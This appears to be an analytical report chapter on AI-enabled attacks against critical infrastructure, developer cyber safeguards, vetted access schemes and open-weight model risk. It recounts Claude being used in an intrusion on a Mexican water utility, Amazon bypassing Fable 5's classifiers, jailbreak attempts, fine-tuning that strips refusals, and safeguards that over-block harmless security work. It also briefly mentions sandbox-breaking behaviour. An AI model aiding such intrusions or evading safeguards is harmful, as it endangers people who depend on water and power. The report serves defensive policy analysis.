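Critical infrastructure supplies essentials such as electricity, clean water, transport and healthcare, so an attack on it can harm people who have no connection with the computers involved. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers such attacks only briefly, and its cyber section describes no case of attackers using AI against a utility.

Bengio and colleagues list attacks on critical infrastructure, data breaches and ransomware among the things AI can help people do faster and on a larger scale. Their table of trends includes an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations. They judge that AI played a limited and probably secondary role across everything they group under theft of data and login details, but they give no separate estimate for industrial ransomware. They also include stronger infrastructure among the ways a society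 can prepare for attacks that other safeguards fail to stop.

### Two different figures of 87%

The figure of 87% appears twice in the same part of the table, from two sources that measured different things.

Dragos, an industrial security company, documented 1,693 ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in 2024. ASIS International's *Rising Global Tensions Make Industrial Environments Ripe Target* gives Dragos's 2023 count as 905, so documented attacks rose 87%.

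The other is Microsoft (2025), whose annual security report covers July 2024 to June 2025 unless it states otherwise. Microsoft found an 87% increase in campaigns to disrupt customers of Azure, its cloud computing service, through destructive acts such as ransomware or mass deletion. Bengio and colleagues shorten this to an increase in "ransomware or other destructive attacks" and leave out Azure. The match between the two companies' findings is a coincidence, though a reader could easily think they had confirmed the same trend.

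Even the Dragos figure mainly reflects attacks on manufacturers, which suffered 638 of the 905 attacks in 2023 (70%), while electricity companies suffered 20. Manufacturing was still the hardest-hit sector in 2024. Stopping a factory can be very expensive, but it seldom leaves a city without power or water.

Attacks have continued to increase. Infosecurity Magazine's *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* gives Dragos's count for 2025.

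| Year | Dragos's count | Rise on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 905 | 49.5% |
| 2024 | 1,693 | 87% |
| 2025 | 3,300 | 95% |

The number of victims was already growing quickly in 2023, well before AI agents could carry out much of an intrusion, which supports the view that AI was a secondary cause. Dragos also tracked more ransomware groups that attack industry, 119 in 2025 compared with 80 in 2024, so the number of victims per group rose much less than the total, from about 21 to 28. AI may have helped some of the new groups start, but the prospect of easy money could also explain why they appeared.

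Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, gave SANS, a security training organisation, a simpler explanation for the 2024 figure. He said criminals had learned that disrupting industrial systems, even indirectly, gets ransoms paid faster, though they had not become experts in those systems. He also said the count includes only verified cases, so the true number is probably higher.

### Why industrial systems are different

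Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment in power, water, transport and industry. For example, a small computer called a programmable logic controller may turn on a pump when a tank is nearly empty. An attacker who breaks into a water company's office network can steal customers' data, but needs to reach the operational technology to control the pumps.

Several weaknesses in industrial systems help an attacker who has already got in. Equipment often stays in service for decades, and installing a software fix can mean stopping the plant. Dragos reports that 70% of the flaws it identified were deep inside industrial networks, where they are hard to fix without disrupting operations. Many plants also use old communication standards that have little security, and few operators monitor this traffic closely.

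A well-designed plant separates its industrial network from its office network, which should make it difficult for attackers to get in. But Dragos often finds hidden connections between the two at companies that believe they have separated them. It also found insecure remote access at 65% of the sites it assessed.

An attacker who reaches the controllers may still be unable to cause serious physical harm. Many plants have safety devices that work independently of the main control system, such as a valve that opens mechanically when pressure gets too high. The attacker also has to know what the equipment does and how the plant will respond. In Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), researchers at the security company Kaspersky describe many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". They say attacks on machinery differ mainly in whether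 the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it.

Malware made specifically for industrial systems is therefore rare. Dragos knew of only nine families by the end of 2024. One of them, FrostyGoop, cut off the heating in more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine in freezing weather, so the few attackers with the right knowledge can do great harm.

Disruption takes much less knowledge than sabotage. At one food plant, an attacker locked operators out of their control system by changing its login details. Ransomware can also stop production without specialist skill. Among the ransomware incidents that Dragos helped handle in 2024, 75% led to a partial shutdown of operational technology and the other 25% to a full one. Shutdowns are probably less common across all ransomware attacks, since a company is more likely to call in an industrial specialist after its plant has stopped.

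AI could increase the danger to critical infrastructure by helping more attackers break into office networks, which would cause more shutdowns of the kind that already happen. It could also give attackers engineering knowledge, which would be the greater change because their lack of it now prevents much of the worst damage.

### An industrial security contest

CAI, an AI agent developed by Alias Robotics, did well in a contest on industrial systems that Dragos held in October 2025, in which more than 1,000 teams had 48 hours to solve 34 challenges. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe the performance of their company's agent. CAI had come 20th in the Hack The Box contest that the International AI Safety Report's "top 5%" claim is based on.

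CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges, led the contest during the eighth hour and finished sixth. The top three teams, all human, each solved 33, and no team solved the remaining one.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise CAI's speed. It reached 10,000 points in 5.4 hours, a rate 37% higher than the average for the five teams that finished above it. But one of those teams took more than 20 hours, which pulled the average down, and the fastest human team reached 10,000 points only ten minutes after CAI.

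People also helped the agent by fetching the challenges, submitting its answers and giving it occasional guidance. CAI used every official hint available for the challenges it attempted, and the published scores do not include the point deductions for using them.

The company stopped CAI after 24 hours, a limit that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they had planned as part of their research. They also say that the two remaining challenges seemed to need specialised knowledge or creativity beyond the agent. CAI had already tried and failed to solve both, so it might not have won even with more time. One was a 1,000-point hardware problem that only the top three teams solved, so the best people still had an advantage on the hardest industrial task.

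Most of the challenges were also closer to investigating an attack than to carrying one out. Contestants examined suspicious files, system logs and recordings of network traffic. Some challenges needed little industrial knowledge, and CAI solved one 400-point challenge with a simple text search. The result is good evidence that AI can help defenders analyse an incident quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could operate or damage a plant, which no challenge required.

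Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also describe a test on real equipment, in which CAI found serious weaknesses in a manufacturer's internet-connected heat pumps. They told the manufacturer in June 2025. Fixing the weaknesses required only changes to settings, but they were still there more than 120 days later.

### Tests on a simulated control system

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more directly whether AI can attack an industrial system. Besides its simulated corporate network, it built Cooling Tower, a simulation in which a model has to get through ordinary computer systems and then attack an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

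In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the industrial control system test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed. Both models got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial part, so their failures provide almost no evidence about their ability to attack the control system itself.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. With only ten attempts, the result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but even one success shows that the model could complete the industrial steps in this simulation. The improvement came from a newer version of the same model, so a test result can go out of date before a developer announces a new model.

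Like AISI's simulated corporate network, Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and the model already had access to the network when the test began. A single simulated plant also cannot represent the variety of real plants, many of which have unique equipment and settings. AISI is building harder simulations that include active defences.

Other tests have examined the equipment that utilities use. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes research in which Claude helped develop ways to attack controllers common at water utilities. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on further research from October that found AI improving at such attacks.

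Defenders can run the same kind of test on their own systems. Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, working with Anthropic, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, and did so much faster than a human expert could have. A utility with such a simulation could test its defences more often without risking its real equipment.

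### The attack on a Mexican water utility

The best-documented real case began in January 2026, a month before the International AI Safety Report 2026 came out. An unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations and broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them. Most were malicious programs that AI had written.

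According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had not set out to reach industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server linking that network to the industrial systems, identified it as important and looked for a way in. Claude's attempts to guess the password failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the utility's operational technology.

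Dragos concludes that AI did not give the attacker any new ability specific to industrial systems. The methods were already public, and AI mainly made the work much faster. But AI also supplied knowledge that this attacker lacked, by recognising a valuable industrial target among ordinary office computers. A person with no experience of water systems might have overlooked that server, though nobody can be sure because there is no record of how the attacker would have fared without AI.

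This account is more reliable than most threat-intelligence reports because it is based on the attacker's own files and comes from companies that did not make the AI models. Dragos sells industrial security, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that operators need better monitoring of their industrial networks. The conclusion is still reasonable, because if AI helps intruders find industrial systems within hours, operators have less time to detect the intrusion.

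### Attacks on American utilities

In late July 2026, hackers attacked water systems in several US states. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some took their systems offline and ran them by hand. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that groups linked to Iran are suspected. The attacks did harm, but neither their scale nor their suspected link to Iran is evidence that the attackers needed AI.

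On 19 August, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using programs written with AI against a widely used family of Siemens controllers in the United States (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies called this an "active threat" and said it could damage equipment and cause safety incidents.

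This is the strongest official statement so far that attackers are using AI against infrastructure. However, the agencies described the hackers as surveying targets and developing their capabilities, which are early stages of an attack. The agencies did not name a group or a country. The warning came less than three weeks after the attacks on water systems, but the timing alone does not establish that the same campaign was behind the activity it described.

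Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, draws a broader conclusion from that summer's attacks. The conclusion is plausible, given how much AI helps with ordinary hacking, but the public evidence for it is still thin. The attacker in the Mexican case never got past the login page of the connecting server, the American warning was about preparations for attacks, and neither involved a hospital. After the Mexican case, Dragos said it had not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that public discussion had sometimes exaggerated the danger.

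Utilities and governments may also know of cases they have not made public. Dragos finds that many industrial operators keep too few records to establish what caused an incident, so even a thorough investigation may not show whether the attacker used AI.

### What operators can do

The August warning called on operators to treat the threat "with urgency" and to start by checking their controllers. The hackers were looking for controllers that anyone could reach over the public internet, so disconnecting them from it would remove the easiest targets.

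AISI recommends basic measures that help whether or not attackers use AI: regular security updates, strict access controls, secure settings and thorough logs. Updates are the hardest of these for a plant that cannot easily shut down. Dragos suggests setting priorities, and estimates that only 6% of flaws in operational technology need immediate attention. Another 63% can wait for planned maintenance, and 31% pose too little risk to be worth fixing unless circumstances change. AI has helped to discover a surge of flaws, but a utility may need to fix only a small share of them urgently, provided its staff can tell which ones matter.

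Bengio and colleagues concentrate on limiting the damage once an attack succeeds. Their examples include dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, shutting down infected systems automatically, and having backup systems to keep essential services running. They also recommend keeping offline copies of data so that an organisation can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. They acknowledge that there is little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related threats. Switching to manual operation, as the American utilities did, is a simple resilience measure, but it works only if enough staff still know how to run the plant by hand.

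Operators may also overestimate how prepared they are. Bengio and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries about readiness for attacks on critical infrastructure, but the survey measured only perceptions. Dragos found hidden connections at companies that thought their networks were separate, which is a reason to distrust such answers. Dragos also reports that many industrial organisations have no plan for responding to an attack on their operational technology, or have never tested the plan they have.

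Jones reports growing support in the United States for both stricter oversight of utilities and more money for them. Stricter standards need to come with funding, because a small water company that cannot afford a security specialist will not be able to meet them.

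## Safeguards against cyber misuse

Operators can make their own systems harder to attack, and AI developers can try to keep attackers from using their models. Developers already try to prevent the use of their models for biological weapons, but deciding which cyber requests to block is harder.

### The same request from attackers and defenders

A programmer might ask an AI model whether a piece of code is safe in order to fix any flaws. An attacker who has copied the same code from a public project can ask the same question in the same words, and a correct answer helps both of them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example, "find vulnerabilities in my code". Including the word "my" doesn't prove that the user owns the code.

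Relatively few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer can block these dual-use requests and inconvenience only a small group. Blocking dual-use cyber requests would affect more people, because checking code for flaws is an ordinary part of programming. Some security specialists also work as penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to show where the defences fail. A tester and a criminal may need exactly the same help, and the only difference is permission, which a model usually cannot verify.

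Anthropic divides the most dangerous cyber requests into two groups, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. "Prohibited use" covers work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, while "high-risk dual use" covers work that also has defensive purposes, such as exploiting a flaw. Opus and Sonnet models block both, but Anthropic can reduce the dual-use restrictions for customers who pass a check. Anyone can still request ordinary code review, so an attacker can ask whether a piece of code is safe.

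### What developers did in 2025

In 2025 developers relied heavily on detecting attackers and closing their accounts. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied were some of those Anthropic banned that year. Closing an account stops the attacker from getting more help through it, but they keep whatever the model has already produced. Bengio and colleagues report that companies also used classifiers to spot distinctive requests, such as those for malware. OpenAI added cyber safeguards to its releases that year, and with GPT-5.2 it began training its models specifically to handle cyber requests safely.

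Anthropic was slower to block cyber requests than biological ones. Its biological classifiers started blocking answers in May 2025, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model in early April 2026, had no cyber safeguards of this kind. A biological attack could do far more harm than a cyberattack, which is a good reason to have started with biology. But criminals were already using AI for cyberattacks, so the delay probably allowed some harm.

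Developers also built products for defenders. In October 2025 OpenAI announced Aardvark and Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, AI agents that find flaws in software and propose repairs. OpenAI said Aardvark had found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a test, while Google DeepMind said CodeMender had contributed 72 repairs to open-source projects in six months. Aardvark, later renamed Codex Security, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws by April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Security, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These totals do not show how many of the flaws people would have found and fixed without AI.

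Some companies had also begun to limit certain products to organisations they had vetted. Bengio and colleagues cover this practice in one sentence, but in 2026 it became the main way of releasing the strongest cyber models.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model refuses clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing login details, and classifiers monitor for suspicious activity. Users who verify their identity face fewer restrictions on security work, though they are still not allowed to write malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams that defend open-source software and critical infrastructure.

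In April OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By then it had classified GPT-5.4 as having "high" cyber capability, its label for models that could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. The most thoroughly vetted users could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses security work less often and can examine a program without its source code. OpenAI also gave this version to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test its abilities and safeguards.

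OpenAI argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It therefore prefers objective criteria, such as proof of identity, which it can increasingly check automatically. Proof of identity does not show what a person intends. Its main value is that a verified user who misuses the model is no longer anonymous. This benefit depends on OpenAI being able to see what the user does, and it warns that it may limit access for customers who do not let it keep records.

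### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public, because it considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that received access, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

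Anthropic enlarged the group in early June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a public release would need safeguards that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. About a week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this was less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

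Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it released Fable 5 with safeguards it admitted were imprecise, which makes the change less contradictory than it looks. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When Fable's classifiers detect a high-risk cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that its safeguards, including those for biology and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions.

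In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so without finding a "universal jailbreak", broadly a way around the safeguards that works for many different requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. This makes the outside researchers' result less reassuring, since a determined attacker would have more time than the institute did. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak. It hopes to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely, and it keeps records of all use for 30 days partly for this purpose.

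### Government limits on releases

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the cyber risks of advanced AI. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs national security agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary process for assessing unreleased models. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that a president could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing without existing statutory authority or a new law.

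Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, this happened because of a report from Amazon. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, and the model had identified software flaws and in one case supplied a way to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models.

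The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It had already let some American organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, so the version with fewer cyber safeguards returned before the public one. Officials evidently worried more about who was using the model than about its abilities alone.

Anthropic also added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic therefore also needs to monitor accounts, where 100 blocked or suspicious requests should stand out. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It reports that CAISI's researchers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but also that the classifier flags more harmless coding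 requests than before.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations vetted by federal officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as the best route to wider access but did not want it to become the normal procedure.

Critics of the government's approach objected mainly to the lack of clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision on Fable arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The Cato Institute (2026) described the system as "licensing in disguise" and argued that companies could not easily dispute its decisions. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August, but in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unpublished.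 It was unclear which models the framework covered, or whether developers could share those models with other governments.

The episode supports some form of outside review, since Amazon found a weakness that Anthropic then fixed. But if other available models could do the same things, as Anthropic maintains, withdrawing this one did little to stop attackers. A published threshold would let outsiders judge whether the danger justified the response.

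### Who can use Mythos 5.2

Anthropic next tried giving defenders the results of the model's work without direct access to the model. In August it let business customers use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and lists flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because the user cannot tell the model to write an attack. It is safer, but an attacker could still use a description of an unrepaired flaw, so the protection also depends on customers scanning only their own code.

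In October Anthropic opened direct access to many more people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
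| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher can get Defense Access by showing a government identity document and describing their security work. A company that wants Red Team Access must state that it runs background checks on its employees and provide evidence such as professional accreditation or past test reports. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government, and members of Project Glasswing are moving to this tier. In every tier, Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

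On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two again share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 does not help with penetration testing, writing exploits or most biology research. Opus 4.8 still answers the cyber requests that Fable blocks.

The published results mostly concern finding flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. The difference is about 150 flaws, so a vetted customer would get most of this ability from the cheaper model. Mythos may have a larger advantage on flaws that nobody has found before. An unnamed security company told Anthropic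 that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches of Mozilla's code.

### The burden on defenders

Many defenders complain that the safeguards get in the way of harmless work. In April 2026, a security researcher asked Claude Code about patterns in the settings of a common programming tool, and the software blocked the question as a violation of Anthropic's cyber rules (Helton, 2026, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). Anthropic itself warns that its safeguards may block permitted work, even for approved customers.

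As with the biological classifiers, safeguards can interrupt few sessions on average but still heavily burden specialists. Suppose 4% of all sessions involved security work, and the safeguards interrupted all of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate would be just under 5%, the limit Anthropic reported for Fable 5, but security specialists could never use the full model.

Anthropic responds that its safeguards are becoming more precise. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says its protection is just as robust. When a request is blocked, users also get an answer from another capable model instead of a refusal. That is enough for much everyday programming, but it helps less when a defender needs to find a flaw that only the strongest model can detect.

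Another problem with vetting is that AI companies now influence which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that the need for approval and a large budget widened the gap between rich and poor defenders. Defense Access partly addresses this criticism because individuals on ordinary paid plans can apply. Cost remains an obstacle, although Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security.

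### Late and leaky protection

Other critics doubt that the restrictions keep attackers out. Amazon's report showed that someone could get past Fable's classifiers within days of its release. A criminal might also get around vetted access by stealing an approved user's login. Anthropic requires extra login checks and frequent replacement of the keys that connect customers' software to its models, and it will tighten both rules for Defense Access on 15 December. It asks organisations to attest that they comply with these measures, so it partly relies on their word.

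Restrictions on the strongest models also do little to stop attackers who only need weaker ones. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the banned accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, a product available to ordinary customers. Anthropic has since added blocking to its Opus and Sonnet models, but did so after the 2025 espionage campaign and much of the other misuse it had recorded. An attacker can also avoid all these checks by downloading an open-weight model.

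The developers reply that even temporary protection can be worthwhile. Anthropic expected other developers to reach Mythos-level abilities soon, and designed Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's September 2026 report found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable. This is consistent with the restrictions having worked so far, although the company could have missed a careful attacker.

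The value of a head start depends on how many flaws defenders repair before it ends. Three security organisations, including SANS, have jointly warned that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI will find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, according to CyberScoop. Organisations that are already behind on repairs would benefit more from money and staff for that work than from earlier access to a model that finds flaws.

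## Open-weight models and the case of gpt-oss

Restricting the strongest cyber models gives defenders a head start only until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, which attackers can use without applying for access.

### What developers lose by publishing weights

Most safeguards that AI companies use run on the companies' own computers, alongside the model. These include classifiers, which can block only the requests that pass through them, and account closures, which stop only attackers who need an account. Someone who runs a model privately avoids both, and the developer never learns what they asked.

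A model's training to refuse harmful requests carries over when its weights are released, but users can remove it. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or motive to do so. This offers limited protection, because one skilled person can publish an altered copy for everyone else. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that people have already done this with many open models.

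Developers also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which makes it harder for casual users to find, but copies continue to circulate. These copies also make flaws hard to fix. When Amazon found a weakness in Fable 5, Anthropic could add a classifier for every user at once, but the developer of an open model cannot make anyone install a better version.

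Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to test both the model they plan to release and the versions a malicious user could make from it. They also discuss judging a release by its "marginal risk", meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. Marginal risk is hard to estimate, and small increases accumulate. Ten releases that each raised the risk by a seemingly minor 5% would together raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰).

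### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI concentrated its safety tests on the larger one.

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this is little evidence of how a version altered by an attacker would behave, so they made altered versions themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. One version almost never refused. The team then trained one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity, and kept all of them private.

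OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could bring the model up to High capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For the first question, OpenAI mainly compared the model with o3, a closed model it had placed below High. For the second, it used three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

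In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge but lower than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. It did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

Extra training helped less in cybersecurity. The altered model came within three percentage points of o3 on professional capture-the-flag puzzles, but without hints neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which cybersecurity training did not correct.

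OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the altered version. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and could question the team for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. It rejected advice to drop ProtocolQA, the test of errors in published procedures, from its criteria for High capability. Keeping the test favoured release, since gpt-oss fell short on it. But OpenAI had also added a test with unpublished procedures, partly in response to the reviewers, and gpt-oss fell short on that one too.

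### What the test could and could not establish

This was a much better test than counting refusals. It showed that a skilled team using OpenAI's own training methods could not raise the model's capabilities far beyond o3's. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it could not establish an upper limit on those capabilities, because an attacker might have better data or tools. Methods will also improve while the weights stay available.

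The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks because, in the same month, OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as High capability as a precaution, even though that model too had only about matched o3 in SecureBio's tests. By that standard, gpt-oss might also have counted as High, and OpenAI could not have applied the safeguards it runs itself to a model that people download.

The answer to the second question depended partly on timing. SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally outperformed DeepSeek's model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with it. OpenAI gave these rivals no extra training, so it probably underestimated them, which strengthens its finding that the marginal risk was small. However, gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer's release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series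 of such releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little risk.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers of language models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as some developers of biological AI tools do, so that the safeguard is built into the weights that people download.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The halving had no clear effect, as gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

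*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested more thorough removal of training documents. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents in the main dataset. The team trained one model without any of the flagged documents. For another, it used a small classifier to restore some harmless ones in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

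The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, but much worse on hazardous biology. The team then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Protections that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after the full training, and Bengio and colleagues cite filtering as ten times more effective than those later protections.

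That figure comes from small models that were weaker than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, on which always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. They removed questions that models could guess, but multiple-choice answers remain a rough measure of danger.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone gives it in a document, and the team's strongest combination of attacks defeated every one of its defences. 10,000 steps is also not very much, since each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training material would be a greater obstacle than computing power. The proxy benchmark's questions and datasets, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

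Filtering probably works best for precise facts that appear in few documents. That would explain why halving the biology data achieved so little, since a model can still learn a fact from the remaining half. Filtering is less promising for cybersecurity, because much of a model's ability to attack software comes from general programming skill, which a developer could not remove without ruining the product.

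### How far open models trail

The leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models vary with the ability measured.

| Date of estimate | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

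Bengio and colleagues put open models' general lag at "less than one year", which was correct but suggested a longer delay than Epoch AI had just estimated. Public benchmarks may make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

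In cybersecurity, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag, which was six to ten months in 2025, had narrowed. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the lag has grown again.

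A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved sharply on earlier closed models in April 2026, and UK AISI cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will match them. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not gain the ability to run any code it chose, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, tested with their company-run safeguards off, gained that ability in 20 tasks on average.

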